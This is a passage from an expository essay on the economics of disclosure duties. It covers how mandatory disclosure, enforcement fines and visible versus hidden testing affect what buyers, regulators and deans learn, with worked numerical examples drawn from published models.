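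A duty does help in the cases between these. If 60% of the audience read disclosures and 30% notice silence, a third of sellers again stay silent, and a duty cuts the error from 0.028 to 0.013. Hirshleifer and colleagues prove that when people have only one subject to attend to and notice disclosures more than silences, requiring more disclosure always makes their average belief more accurate.

A firm that must disclose may still choose a time when few people are paying attention. Companies have to report their earnings, but they have some choice of day. Hirshleifer and colleagues cite DellaVigna and Pollet's finding that firms were much more likely to release bad earnings news on a Friday than earlier in the week. Share prices reacted less to Friday announcements at first and caught up over several weeks. Rules about where information appears matter for the same reason. Hirshleifer and colleagues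 describe a long fight among American regulators, legislators and firms over whether the cost of employees' stock options should stay in a footnote or count against reported earnings.

When two subjects compete for attention, a duty to disclose information about one can leave people worse informed about the other. For example, a buyer might need both a furnace and a loan to pay for it, but have time to study only one. Hirshleifer and colleagues model this kind of competition between two unrelated subjects. If one seller discloses and the other doesn't, the disclosure draws attention away from the other's silence. The size of this effect depends on how eye-catching the disclosure is.

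In the extreme case, a duty on one subject draws all of buyers' attention away from the other. Without a duty, the formulas for this case give a silence rate of 41% among sellers on each subject and an average squared error of 0.032 on each. Suppose a law makes furnace sellers disclose everything. Buyers no longer think about a lender's silence, so every lender with below-average terms keeps quiet. The error falls to 0.005 on furnaces but rises to 0.052 on loans. The duty does more harm than good if mistakes about loans matter more than about 1.3 times as much as mistakes about furnaces.

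A duty on both subjects might seem to solve the problem, but Hirshleifer and colleagues show that it can also make beliefs less accurate. Each new disclosure gives people something to learn and takes attention away from something else. The numbers in the extreme case suggest that this is mainly a danger of weak enforcement:

| Share of sellers who stay silent on each subject | Average squared error on each subject |
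|---|---|
| 41% (no duty) | 0.032 |
| 20% | 0.035 |
| 0% | 0.021 |

The duty improves on having no duty only when fewer than about 11% of sellers stay silent. A regulator who reduced that share from 41% to 20% and saw no improvement might reasonably conclude that disclosure had failed, even though getting every seller to disclose would have cut the error by a third. But full compliance may not be possible, and Hirshleifer and colleagues consider partial enforcement more realistic.

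They also point out that nobody can regulate disclosure in every part of life, so there will always be some unregulated subject that a duty could distract people from. When there are many subjects, though, a disclosure on one may hardly affect the others unless people tend to think about them together. The model also assumes that people can attend to only one subject, which makes the effect larger than it would be for a buyer who can skim two. Everything that sellers disclose in the model is true and worth knowing, so the effect doesn't depend on useless facts or on sellers hiding bad news among other disclosures.

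### Can rival advisors replace scepticism?

A buyer who is bad at noticing what a salesman leaves out might do just as well to ask the salesman's competitor. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) found that, contrary to a common belief, competition between interested parties doesn't generally bring out all the relevant facts when the decision-maker is unsophisticated or poorly informed. But if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or even remove the decision-maker's need to be sceptical or to know much about the subject beforehand.

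Suppose that a furnace salesman and a heat pump salesman both know all twenty facts about the furnace, and can prove them. The furnace salesman shows the buyer the facts that favour the furnace, and the heat pump salesman shows her the ones that count against it. She hears all twenty, even if she never asks herself what either man left out. But if the second salesman were selling another furnace with the same fragile heat exchanger, neither would mention that flaw, and having two salesmen wouldn't protect her.

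Milgrom and Roberts found that competition between advisors can also work if the decision-maker is trying to advance the parties' welfare. In other settings, she needs both competing advisors and her own scepticism. If she is sophisticated enough, and knows the relevant questions and what each party wants, she may not need competition. A findings duty is therefore most useful to a naive decision-maker who hears from only one advisor, or from several who want her to overlook the same thing.

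Competition can help a naive buyer even if nobody criticises anybody else's product. Hoffmann, Inderst and Ottaviani (2019), in *Persuasion through Selective Disclosure*, study sellers who can show only one of their product's two attributes and choose the better one. An unwary buyer doesn't realise that the seller chose which attribute to show. Suppose each attribute is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1, and the seller shows one worth 0.8. The unwary buyer assumes the other is worth the average, 0.5, and values the product at 1.3. A wary buyer knows the other is worth less than 0.8, so she expects it to be worth 0.4 and values the product at 1.2.

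When two similar sellers both do this, the unwary buyer overvalues both products but still prefers the one with the better displayed attribute. The wary buyer would choose the same one, so at fixed prices the unwary buyer's mistake doesn't harm her. It can harm her when there is only one seller, because she compares an inflated estimate of the new furnace's value with the true value of keeping her old one.

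A rule against choosing the better attribute could make matters worse. If the seller had to pick at random, a wary buyer's average squared error would be 0.083. It falls to 0.042 if he shows the better attribute, because she also learns that the hidden one is no better. Hoffmann and colleagues find that wary buyers learn more from the better attribute than from a random one for many common distributions of value. This is an argument against making the seller choose at random when he can show only one fact, but not against making him show both when there is room.

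### When naive buyers keep prices down

When competing sellers also set prices, naive buyers can benefit other buyers. Ispano and Schwardmann call naive buyers "cursed", a game theory term for people who don't see how others' behaviour depends on what those others know. In their main model, two firms each have either high or zero quality, and both firms know both qualities. They choose their prices at the same time as they decide whether to disclose.

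With only one firm, a duty works as its supporters hope. It stops a firm with a worthless product from staying silent and selling to the cursed buyers at the price of an average product.

With two firms of different quality, the good firm discloses and the bad one stays silent. Cursed buyers think that the silent firm's product is decent, so the good firm has to keep its own price low if it wants their custom. All buyers then enjoy the low price. Suppose a good furnace is worth $10,000, a poor one is worthless, and half of all furnaces are good. The model gives these results when one firm has a good furnace and the other a poor one:

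| Share of buyers who are cursed | Average price of the good furnace | Share of all buyers who get the worthless one | Average gain per buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $5,000 | 0% | $5,000 |
| 20% | $9,530 | 16% | −$160 |
| 0% | $10,000 | 0% | $0 |

If a duty made two-thirds of the cursed buyers sceptical, the market would move from the first row to the second. Too few cursed buyers would remain for the good firm to cut its price for them, so it would mostly charge the sceptical buyers close to full value. The remaining cursed buyers would choose the worthless furnace 78% of the time and lose about $2,700 each on average. Both firms would earn more than before, including the one that sells the worthless furnace. Ispano and Schwardmann find that whenever that firm gains from a policy of this kind, consumers lose.

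A perfect duty, which corrects every buyer's belief, stops anyone from buying the worthless furnace. But the good firm then charges the full $10,000, so buyers do much worse than in the first row. If only 20% of buyers misread silence at the start, a perfect duty would leave buyers slightly better off. The case for a duty therefore depends on how often people buy the wrong thing. The number who misread silence can mislead, since most buyers in the first row misread it and nobody buys the worthless furnace.

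The result has limits even within the model. If both firms have the same quality, competition drives the price down to cost whatever buyers believe. When Ispano and Schwardmann let firms choose how much to invest in quality, a perfect duty always increases the combined gains of firms and consumers because it makes developing a good product more profitable. An imperfect duty can still reduce those gains.

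In Daughety and Reinganum's model, a firm with a safe product can either pay to prove that it is safe or signal this through its price. If a few buyers assume that every product is safe, the price signal costs the firm less, so it has less reason to pay for proof.

A duty can't raise prices in this way when the advisor doesn't set them. If a patient takes a useless drug because her doctor didn't mention the failed trials, her mistake doesn't keep the price of a better drug down for anyone else. Showing her the trial results therefore corrects her belief without making other people's treatment more expensive, provided she can understand the results and has time to read them.

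## Does a duty to report findings make the advisor look for less?

Sellers often decide for themselves whether to test, though the furnace example has so far assumed that no law could change whether the salesman has a test report. A salesman who would have to publish a bad result can avoid doing so by never running the test, which is the main economic objection to a findings duty. In *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) describe the paradox that a seller will fail to test and disclose only if disclosure is mandatory.

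For example, suppose a furnace is equally likely to be good or bad, and the seller doesn't know which. A test that costs 0.1 would tell him for certain. He can prove the result, but he can't prove that he never tested. His payoff is the probability the buyer assigns to the furnace being good, so he gets 1 if he proves that it is good and 0 if she learns that it is bad.

If the law requires the seller to disclose any test result he has, and is perfectly enforced, the buyer can infer that a silent seller hasn't tested and will value his furnace at 0.5. A seller who tests gets 1 or 0 with equal probability, an average of 0.5, or 0.4 after paying 0.1 for the test. The seller therefore does better not to test, and the buyer learns nothing about the furnace.

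Without the duty, the seller can hide a bad result. If the buyer thought he hadn't tested, he would earn 1 with a good result and 0.5 by hiding a bad one, or 0.65 on average after the cost of the test. That is more than the 0.5 he would earn without testing, so he tests. But the buyer can work this out. Once she expects sellers to test, she takes silence to mean a bad result and values a silent seller's furnace at 0. Testing then yields 0.4 on average and not testing yields nothing, so every seller tests. Sellers report good results, and the buyer infers the bad ones from silence. She therefore learns every result even though sellers are allowed to hide them, whereas she learns nothing under the duty to report.

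The sellers would prefer the duty, which leaves them with 0.5 each because they no longer have to test to escape suspicion. An industry that welcomes a duty to report findings may do so because it expects to run fewer tests.

Bar-Gill and Porat (2017), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, point out that Matthews and Postlewaite assume testing is free. In the example, a seller under the duty would be indifferent to a free test, because honest results raise the buyer's belief as much as they lower it on average, so any cost would deter him from testing. This depends on his payoff rising linearly with her belief. If her being nearly certain is worth far more to him than her seeing even odds, he may want to test despite the cost.

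If the test costs more, sellers' choice to test can depend on what buyers expect. Suppose it costs 0.3. If the buyer thinks nobody tests, a seller expects 0.45 from testing, after subtracting the cost, and 0.5 from staying silent, so nobody tests. If she thinks everybody tests, testing yields 0.2 and silence yields nothing, so everybody tests. Pavan and Tirole's *Exposure to the Unexpected, Duty of Disclosure, and Contract Design* (2023) calls this tendency to gather as much information as others expect "expectation conformity".

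The good outcome without a duty also depends on the buyer being sceptical. A naive buyer still thinks a silent seller's furnace has a 0.5 chance of being good, so the seller tests, shows good results and hides bad ones. The buyer's average estimate is then 0.75, although only half the furnaces are good. If 0.5 is enough to make her buy, she buys every bad furnace, as she would have under the duty, and the testing has no effect on what she buys.

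### Is the extra testing worth paying for?

Even when the buyer is sceptical, more testing isn't always better. If she would buy the furnace whatever the test showed, the result only changes how much each seller gets, and the 0.1 spent on the test is wasted. If the result would stop her installing a furnace that cracks, the test may be worth much more than 0.1.

Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, bases his analysis on this distinction between mere foreknowledge and information that can raise the value of what is sold. Schweizer (2013), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information as a Hold-up Problem*, retells a case from Cicero that comes close to pure foreknowledge. A merchant brings grain to Rhodes during a famine and knows that more ships are on the way. If he had paid to find that out, the information would have helped him set his price but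 would not have brought the city any more grain.

Shavell concluded that people who are free to stay silent have too much incentive to acquire information, and that a duty to disclose is socially desirable for sellers. Reduced testing is then a benefit of the duty, because it discourages tests that weren't worth their cost. Golding (1982), in *Disclosure of Product Quality Under Imperfect Information*, had reached a similar view with a model in which firms that are free to stay silent never test too little and may test too much.

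Shavell found that buyers may need the freedom to keep silent in order to have a reason to gather information. For example, a mining company might survey a field before making an offer. If it must tell the owner what it found, he will raise the price by whatever the minerals are worth, and the company has no reason to pay for the survey.

These conclusions depend on assumptions about bargaining and about what the seller knows at the start. In Shavell's model, Schweizer notes, the informed party makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer and so keeps the whole gain from what it learns. But suppose a survey costs $3,000, adds $5,000 to the value of a house on average, and leaves the seller with half of that gain. He would spend $3,000 to get $2,500, so under a duty to disclose he wouldn't commission the survey. In Schweizer's model, permission to stay silent increases the search if the searcher is investigating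 what the deal is worth to himself, but reduces it even further if he is investigating what it is worth to the other party. An advisor who investigates how well a product will serve the receiver is doing the second kind of search, so a duty to report can lead to more investigation than permission to stay silent.

Bar-Gill and Porat drop the assumption that the seller initially knows no more than the buyer. Their seller has lived in a house for ten years and suspects that there is water under the foundations. A survey would show whether there is, and the buyer could then repair any damage. Under a duty to report findings, the owners with the most reason to suspect water avoid the survey, although theirs would be the most useful, because they can pass for owners who have never looked. Owners of sounder houses pay for surveys they don't need so that buyers won't mistake them for owners who suspect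 water.

In the basic version of their model, removing the duty makes matters worse, because sellers never volunteer bad news and the buyer doesn't know to make the repairs. Letting sellers stay silent can work better under other assumptions, for example if the owner can make repairs before selling. Bar-Gill and Porat also propose a compromise, in which the seller must disclose what he knows once the contract is signed. Bad news then can't lower the price, so he has less reason to avoid learning it, and the buyer still finds out about the water in time to deal with it. But the disclosure comes too late for someone who needed the information to decide whether to buy.

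They also consider a buyer who asks, "Did you investigate and get bad news?" If the seller must answer truthfully, the voluntary rule becomes mandatory, so it can survive only if the law lets him lie. An advisor who never lies will say so if he hasn't looked. If the receiver can trust his answers, refusing to answer therefore reveals that he found bad news. Asking the question has much the same effect as a duty to report findings, including on his willingness to look.

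### Testing for harm, and paying for it

Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, study firms that can pay to learn how much harm their products cause. They find that firms learn more when they may keep the results to themselves than when they must disclose them, and that either rule can be better for society.

Suppose a firm sells a medicine that costs nothing to make. Its value to customers, before side effects, is spread evenly between $0 and $100. The medicine is equally likely to be harmless or to do $80 of harm to every customer. If nobody knows which, customers expect $40 of harm, so the firm's best price is $30 and it earns $9 per potential customer. It would earn $25 if everyone knew the medicine was harmless and $1 if everyone knew it was harmful.

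Under a duty, a test raises the firm's average profit from $9 to $13, so it will pay up to $4 for one. If it can hide a bad result from customers who think it hasn't tested, the test is worth $8, and it is worth more if they expect it to test. The value to the firm and its customers together is $6. The duty therefore produces too little testing, and the freedom to stay silent produces too much:

| Cost of the test per potential customer | Total gain with a duty | Total gain without one |
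|---|---|---|
| $3 | $16.50 (tested) | $16.50 (tested) |
| $5 | $13.50 (not tested) | $14.50 (tested) |
| $7 | $13.50 (not tested) | $12.50 (tested) |

All firms in this example face the same testing cost, so without a duty customers can infer that a silent firm has a bad result. Polinsky and Shavell let the cost vary between firms, so a silent firm may never have tested. Suppose half the firms can test at almost no cost and the other half can't test at all. The same firms test under either rule. Without a duty, customers who hear nothing expect about $53 of harm, which is too low for the medicines that failed a test and too high for the untested ones. Some people therefore buy a medicine that does them more harm than good, and others refuse one worth taking. The total gain is about $15.50, compared with $16.50 under a duty.

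In general, a duty to disclose leads to better use of the information firms have but gives them less reason to acquire it. Polinsky and Shavell found no simple condition that determines which effect is larger.

The answer can depend on the liability rule. Under a negligence rule, a firm pays for harm only if it took too little care in making the product. Firms in the model take enough care to avoid liability, so customers still bear the harm and the comparison between mandatory and voluntary disclosure stays the same. Under strict liability, a firm pays for all the harm its product does, however careful it was. Customers don't need to know the risk because the firm will compensate them, so it makes no difference whether disclosure is mandatory. The firm still has a reason to test, since it wants to know what its sales will cost. If it learns that its product is harmful, it raises the price,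 and people buy less even if they don't know about the harm.

Strict liability can even make the firm want to publish bad news. Polinsky and Shavell consider a drug that is safer when taken with meals. A firm that has to pay for the side effects gains by telling patients this, provided the law also denies compensation to patients who ignore the warning. A salesman who had to pay for every cracked heat exchanger would have similar reasons to find out about the cracks and warn his customers. But this depends on full compensation, which is hard to achieve, and there may be no payment large enough for a patient who has lost years of effective treatment.

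### Choosing among many studies

A company may run a series of studies and publish only some of them. Henry (2009), in *Strategic Disclosure of Research Results*, examines a sender who can withhold results from a receiver who can't see how much research he did. In equilibrium, he discloses all his results, but he does more research and is strictly worse off than if the receiver could see his effort.

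Suppose the receiver expects ten studies and the sender has honestly done six. She will suspect that he did ten and hid four bad ones. He can't prove otherwise, so he has to do all ten. The extra studies are the cost in the paper's subtitle, *The Cost of Proving Your Honesty*, and the furnace sellers who ended up with 0.4 instead of 0.5 suffered a similar loss. Henry finds that the extra research can benefit society. When it does, a duty to publish results can reduce welfare, because senders no longer need to do that research.

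This defence of voluntary reporting works only if the receiver has a good idea of how much research to expect. In Gao's market for prediction algorithms, the receiver didn't know how much data each seller had, so sellers could present a selection of their data as all of it. Henry also identifies cases in which the sender withholds evidence, and a duty to report is more attractive in those cases.

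### Audits and fines

In practice, a duty to disclose is rarely enforced perfectly. In *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules*, Dahm, González and Porteiro (2018) model a firm whose product is either effective or harmful. The firm can pay for a test, which may be inconclusive, and must report any bad result. If it reports nothing, an agency inspects the product. The agency detects a harmful product with probability $\rho$, and imposes a fine $F$ if it finds that the firm knew the product was harmful.

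Let $b$ be buyers' belief that the product is effective when neither the firm nor the agency has reported anything, and $\pi(b)$ the firm's profit at that belief. A firm that admits a bad result earns nothing. It therefore reports honestly only if

$$(1-\rho)\,\pi(b) \le \rho F.$$

More inspections raise the expected fine on the right. They also raise $b$, because buyers trust a product more after an inspection finds nothing wrong with it. Dahm and colleagues call this the confidence effect. A firm that hides a bad result and isn't caught benefits from that trust as much as an honest firm does.

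The confidence effect can be strong enough that better detection leads to more concealment. In one of their examples, the product has a 20% chance of being effective, the test gives an answer 20% of the time, and profit equals the cube of buyers' belief that the product is effective, so it can't exceed 1. Suppose the fine is 0.04. By their formulas, if the agency detects half of harmful products, buyers who expect honest reporting see a 33% chance that a product is effective when no bad result has come out. Hiding a bad result then earns 0.019 on average, less than the expected fine of 0.020, so the firm reports it. If the agency detects 80%, buyers' belief rises to 56%. Hiding now earns 0.034, more than the expected fine of 0.032, and the firm starts to conceal some of its bad results. To prevent this, the agency would need to raise the fine when it improves detection.

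Dahm and colleagues mention a related finding from Dye's *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* (2017) that a seller might disclose less often if either the chance of detection or the multiple of damages he must pay rises.

Enforcement also affects whether the firm tests at all. A firm that plans to hide bad results has less reason to test if it expects to be fined for hiding them. An honest firm never pays the fine, so raising the fine further has no effect on it. But if profits rise more than proportionally with buyers' belief, more frequent inspections still discourage an honest firm from testing, because a clean inspection partly replaces the firm's own test.

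This undermines the standard advice about law enforcement, which goes back to Becker (1968), that the government should set the highest fine it can and inspect rarely because inspections are expensive and fines are cheap. Dahm and colleagues give an example with two consumers. The product has a 40% chance of being safe, and a free test reveals the truth 60% of the time. Consumer A will buy if she is at least 44% sure that the product is safe, and consumer B if he is at least 64% sure. Welfare is the firm's profit plus the consumers' gains, minus harm and the cost of inspections.

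| Chance of detection | Fine | What happens | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | The firm tests, and both consumers wait for proof of safety | 480 |
| 9% | 5,000 | The firm tests and reports honestly, but both still wait for proof | 439 |
| 34% | 990 | The firm tests and reports honestly, and A buys unless harm comes to light | 505 |
| 63% | 300 | The firm doesn't test, and both buy unless the agency finds harm | 451 |

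The 5,000 fine secures honest reporting with few inspections, yet it does worse than no enforcement. Inspections deter concealment, and they also reassure A that a product is worth buying when the firm's test was inconclusive. A fine can replace inspections as a deterrent, but it can't give A that reassurance. With too many inspections, though, both consumers buy without proof, so the firm could only lose sales by testing.

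Dahm and colleagues then put a second firm, in another market, under the same enforcement. They calculate total welfare of 1,227 under the third policy, about 1,202 with no enforcement, and 933 if detection and the fine rise just enough to make the second firm's customer buy without proof. They say the second firm hides its bad results under the third policy, and conclude that tolerating some concealment can be optimal. But the example doesn't quite support this. Under that policy, the customer won't buy from a silent firm anyway, so the firm would do better to admit a bad result and avoid the fine. Welfare would be the same if it did.

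A simpler example, using the earlier furnace seller, makes their conclusion easier to believe. His payoff still equals the buyer's belief, but his test now costs 0.06 and gives an answer only 60% of the time. An agency can detect 30% of bad furnaces whether or not he has tested.

| Enforcement | Good furnaces that buyers know are good | Bad furnaces that the agency exposes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 0% |
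| Inspections and a fine of 0.5 | 60% | 30% |
| Inspections and a fine of 1.5 | 0% | 30% |

With the smaller fine, the seller tests, shows good results and risks hiding bad ones. The larger fine would make him honest, so he stops testing. If inspections are cheap enough, the middle policy is better than either extreme, even though every seller with a bad result conceals it. (The inspections do all the good here, and abolishing the fine would do no harm.)

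These examples show only that strict enforcement can backfire. Dahm and colleagues say that enforcement often improved welfare in the examples they explored, and they leave it to later work to measure how much a real duty discourages testing.

### When a duty doesn't put the advisor off looking

A duty to report findings can't discourage a test that the advisor has to run anyway. Polinsky and Shavell say that if the government could perfectly regulate what firms find out, it should also make them disclose it. Actual testing rules cover much less. American bicycle makers have to test their brakes for a rider of 150 pounds, but not for a heavier one, and they don't have to test how long the brake cables last. Mattress makers have to test for fire resistance for 30 minutes, but don't have to find out whether the smoke is toxic. A duty to disclose could still discourage firms from running tests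 that the rules don't require.

A testing requirement also needs its own enforcement. Drug regulators often require further trials after approving a drug, and Dahm and colleagues cite evidence that companies fail to carry them out. In Golding's model, compulsory testing gives firms a reason to improve their products, but whether it raises welfare depends on how that gain compares with the cost of the tests.

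Whether a duty discourages a cheap test depends on what the advisor stands to lose. The firm with the medicine would run any test that cost less than $4, even under a duty. The furnace seller in the opening example wouldn't pay anything for one, because silence already earned him 0.5 and testing could do no better on average. If buyers refused to take an untested furnace, silence would earn him nothing, and he would test under a duty as long as the cost was below 0.5. A regulator that approves no drug without a trial puts companies in this position before approval. After approval, the company has sales to lose, so the objection has more force.

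Many advisors also have reasons to investigate that are unrelated to the sale. A furnace maker may test heat exchangers to improve their design, and will keep testing under a duty to report if the better design is worth more than the cost of the test and any lost sales. Some information, such as customers' complaints, arrives without any search. According to Schweizer, Kronman made a similar distinction in 1978, arguing that the law tends to let people withhold what they learned through deliberate and costly search, but not what they learned casually. And a duty that covers only existing results can't discourage testing unless it leads firms to expect that future results will be covered too.

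Without a duty to report findings, an advisor who finds something bad can sometimes stay silent and appear not to have looked, because the receiver can't see his search. Making the search visible would prevent this, but it can also discourage searching. Herresthal (2020) finds that an advisor whose testing is observable may stop even when further tests could benefit both sides.

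## Should the search be visible as well as the findings?

A result is statistically significant at the 5% level if chance alone would produce one at least as striking no more than one time in twenty. A researcher who checks whether a useless supplement improves any of twenty measures of health will therefore often find one that it seems to improve. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one significant result is

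$$1-0.95^{20} \approx 0.64.$$

How much a reader should trust that result depends on how the researcher found it, as with the furnace salesman's three favourable facts. Suppose the supplement is equally likely to do nothing or to improve exactly one measure, and each test detects a real improvement 80% of the time. If the researcher ran a single test, on the only measure the supplement could affect, the reader should be 94% sure that it works. If the supplement could have affected any of the twenty measures, and he tested them all and reported a significant one, she should be only 59% sure that it does anything.

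If she knows that he ran twenty tests, she can correct for this without seeing the other nineteen results. She can ignore any result that isn't significant at the 0.25% level, which brings a useless supplement's chance of passing back to just under 5%. This is a strong argument for a search duty. But an advisor may search differently when the receiver is watching, just as an advisor who must report bad findings may avoid looking for them. In several economic models, the receiver learns more when she can't see the search.

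### Choosing the test in the open

Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017), in *Disclosure of endogenous information*, study an advisor who openly chooses what evidence to gather and can prove exactly what he found. According to Lou's (2023) summary in *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure*, disclosure requirements never change the set of possible outcomes in this setting. The receiver knows which test the advisor ran, so she knows that he has a result and assumes the worst if he withholds it. A duty to disclose findings is therefore redundant here, but the advisor can still influence her by choosing which test to run.

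Lou gives the example of a professor who wants a raise. The dean thinks there is a 20% chance that his research is good. She will give him a small raise if she concludes that the chance is at least 40%, and a big one if she concludes that it is at least 80%. The small raise is worth 1 to him and the big one 1.2. He gathers evidence by giving seminars, submitting papers to journals or seeking outside offers. In the model, he can design a test with any error rates.

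If the dean can see which tests the researcher runs, his best choice is a lenient one that good research always passes and bad research passes three times in eight. He then passes half the time, and a pass means his research has a 40% chance of being good, which is just enough for a small raise. His average payoff is 0.5. The dean learns a little, as the average squared error in her estimate falls from 0.16 to 0.12 if we count good research as 1 and bad research as 0.

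### A rule against skipping earlier results

Now suppose the dean can't see which tests the professor runs. Lou adds a rule that if the professor shows any result, he must also show every earlier one, though he may still hide later ones. A company is in a similar position if it reports its finances up to a date it chooses and leaves out what came after.

Passing the lenient test no longer convinces the dean. If it did, the professor could pass it and then secretly run a second test that reveals for certain whether his research is good. He would show a good result and get the big raise, or hide a bad one and keep the small raise. His average payoff would rise from 0.5 to 0.54, and he would get the small raise only when his research was bad.

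He therefore needs a test that leaves him nothing to gain by looking further. In Lou's solution, good research always passes and bad research passes only one time in sixteen. The chance of a pass is

$$\tfrac{1}{5} + \tfrac{4}{5}\times\tfrac{1}{16} = \tfrac{1}{4},$$

and 80% of passes come from good research. The professor therefore gets a big raise 25% of the time and nothing otherwise. The 2023 draft, marked as preliminary, prints 40% where this figure should be. That can't be right, because if the dean gave big raises 40% of the time and was correctly 80% sure each time, at least 32% of research would have to be good, and only 20% is.

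Hiding the search lowers the professor's payoff from 0.5 to 0.3 and cuts the dean's squared error from 0.12 to 0.04. This is the best equilibrium for the professor, so the dean isn't relying on his goodwill.

The rule against skipping stops a professor from retaking the strict test until he passes and then showing only the pass. If his research is bad, passing would take sixteen attempts on average. He can still retake the test, but he has to show his failures too. However many tests he runs, the chance that his complete record ever makes his research look 80% likely to be good can't exceed 25%, because evidence shown in full can't raise a rational receiver's beliefs on average.

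The dean might do even better without the rule, though. If tests are free and the professor can leave out failures, she will ignore any result that bad research could produce by luck, since he could keep trying until he got it. But if there is a test that bad research can never pass, a professor with good research will take it and show her the result, and she will learn the truth. Escudé (2023), in *Covert learning and disclosure*, finds something similar in a more general model of free, hidden learning. The receiver does best when the only thing the advisor can prove is that the product is certainly good.

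Most real tests leave some room for luck. If every test does, and the professor can repeat tests as often as he likes and leave out the failures, nothing he shows will persuade a rational dean. The rule then lets her learn something when she would otherwise learn nothing.

### Stopping while ahead

Unlike the professor, who gets no raise unless he produces some evidence, a company with a drug already on the market may be better off producing none. Herresthal (2022), in *Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, models a company that can go on testing its drug until a deadline, when a regulator decides whether to withdraw it. Both want to keep a safe drug on the market and withdraw an unsafe one. Each has a safety standard, the lowest probability of safety at which it would keep the drug, and the regulator's is higher.

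Testing is free, and the company can't fake the results. At some random moment, testing may prove that the drug is safe or that it is unsafe. Proof tends to arrive sooner for a safe drug, so the longer testing goes on without proof either way, the worse the drug looks.

If the regulator sees the tests and their results, the company may stop just before she changes her mind. Let $q_0$ be the probability of safety at the start and $s$ the regulator's standard, and let proof arrive at rate $\lambda_1$ for safe drugs and $\lambda_0$ for unsafe ones. If there has been no news, her belief falls to her standard at time

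$$t^* = \frac{\log\frac{q_0}{1-q_0} - \log\frac{s}{1-s}}{\lambda_1-\lambda_0}.$$

With a prior of 0.8, a standard of 0.6 and a rate difference of 1 per year, this is about 0.98 years. If the company stops then, the drug stays on the market. If it continues and finds nothing by the deadline, the regulator withdraws the drug, even if the company still wants to sell it.

Whether it stops depends on how much it cares about safety. Suppose proof arrives at a rate of 1.5 per year for safe drugs and 0.5 for unsafe ones, and the deadline is two years. By Herresthal's formulas, a company with a standard below about 25% stops at 0.98 years. A company with a standard between 25% and 35% continues, because it values the chance to find out that the drug is unsafe. (If its standard is above 35%, it agrees with the regulator about what to do after two years without news, so hiding the search makes no difference.)

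If the search is hidden, both kinds of company test for the full two years, at least in the equilibrium that companies like best. They report proof that a drug is unsafe and otherwise say nothing. A regulator who hears nothing can be 92% sure that the drug is safe, so she keeps it. The example then gives these results:

| Company's standard | Search and results | Unsafe drugs withdrawn | Safe drugs withdrawn |
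|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Visible | 39% | 0% |
| 30% | Visible | 100% | 5% |
| Either | Hidden | 63% | 0% |

When the company's standard is 10%, both sides gain from hidden search. The company uses the second year to look for dangers that even it would take seriously, and tells the regulator if it finds one. When the standard is 30%, the regulator loses from hidden search. The company would have run the same tests in public, and secrecy only lets it hide that two years of testing found no proof of safety. Out of 1,000 drugs, visible search would remove about 74 more unsafe ones and 40 more safe ones, which is worthwhile for a regulator with a 60% standard.

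The company and the regulator can both gain from secret testing only if the regulator is initially inclined to keep the drug. If her initial confidence in the drug is below her standard for keeping it, the company has nothing to lose by testing in public and will continue until the deadline. The company also has to care at least a little about safety. If it wants to sell the drug whatever the truth, and the regulator is already willing to keep it, the company won't test in secret or in public.

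The case for secrecy has a weakness even when these conditions hold, because it requires companies that have proved their drug safe to stay silent too. Otherwise the regulator would take silence to mean that two years of testing had found nothing, put the chance of safety at 35%, and withdraw the drug. In the example, companies with proof have no reason to speak, since silence already keeps their drug on the market. But Herresthal points out that a company would rather show its proof if it thought the regulator's standard might be high enough for her to withdraw the drug after silence. The same problem can arise if companies lose by waiting. A company with proof of safety will then report it immediately, and the regulator will learn to read later silence as a lack of proof. An equilibrium in which companies stay silent can still exist if evidence builds up gradually.

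The regulator can do better than complete secrecy by inspecting some records at random. A company with a 10% standard will still test for the full two years if the chance of inspection is no more than about 17%. At that rate, she withdraws 70% of unsafe drugs and fewer than 1% of safe ones. If she inspects more often, the company again stops testing at 0.98 years. She would need to know the company's standard to set the right rate, and the company has an incentive to claim that it is easily discouraged.

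### An advisor who would rather not know

The company in Herresthal's model tests for free and has some interest in the truth. *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2022) assumes instead that evidence costs money and that the advisor wants only to raise the receiver's estimate. The advisor chooses how precise his evidence will be, paying more for greater precision, and then decides whether to pay a fee to have it certified.

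If the receiver can see how the sender gathers evidence, the sender gathers none. He can show her that he hasn't looked, so he has the same reason not to pay for evidence as the furnace seller who had to report his test results.

If the receiver can't see the sender's search, the sender can't prove that he hasn't looked. When evidence is easy enough to get, he is tempted to look secretly and certify any good news, so the receiver no longer takes his silence to mean that he knows nothing. Whitmeyer and Zhang find that hiding the search never makes the receiver worse off, and makes her strictly better off whenever it leads the sender to learn something.

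Suppose a furnace's value is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1, certification costs 0.1, and evidence costs almost nothing. With a visible search, the buyer's average squared error is 0.083, the same as if there were no salesman. With a hidden search, the salesman finds out whether the value is above 0.2 and pays for certification if it is. The buyer's error then falls to 0.043.

That is still a lot of error, since the salesman could have learned the exact value at almost no cost. If he had learned it and certified every value above 0.2, her error would have been below 0.001. But certifying the exact values would bring him the same average price as certifying only that they lie above 0.2, so he avoids the small extra cost. If exact evidence cost more than about 0.03, he wouldn't look at all, even if he could do so in secret.

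Raising the certification fee can help the buyer. With a fee of 0.25 and nearly free evidence, the salesman finds out whether the furnace is in the top half, and the buyer's error falls to 0.021. If certification is free but evidence isn't, he learns nothing.

Suppose certification is free and buyers value a silent seller's furnace at 0.1. A seller whose evidence pointed to exactly 0.1 would gain by looking a little further, because he could certify an improvement and hide a decline. No seller would stay at 0.1, so buyers would be wrong to expect it. In the only equilibrium, the seller gathers no evidence and certifies that, as far as he knows, the furnace is average. This result depends on the seller being able to prove that he knows nothing, which few real advisors can do.

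Whitmeyer and Zhang also suggest that a visible search might sometimes be better for the receiver if the advisor could falsify or hide evidence.

### Preregistration and faked results

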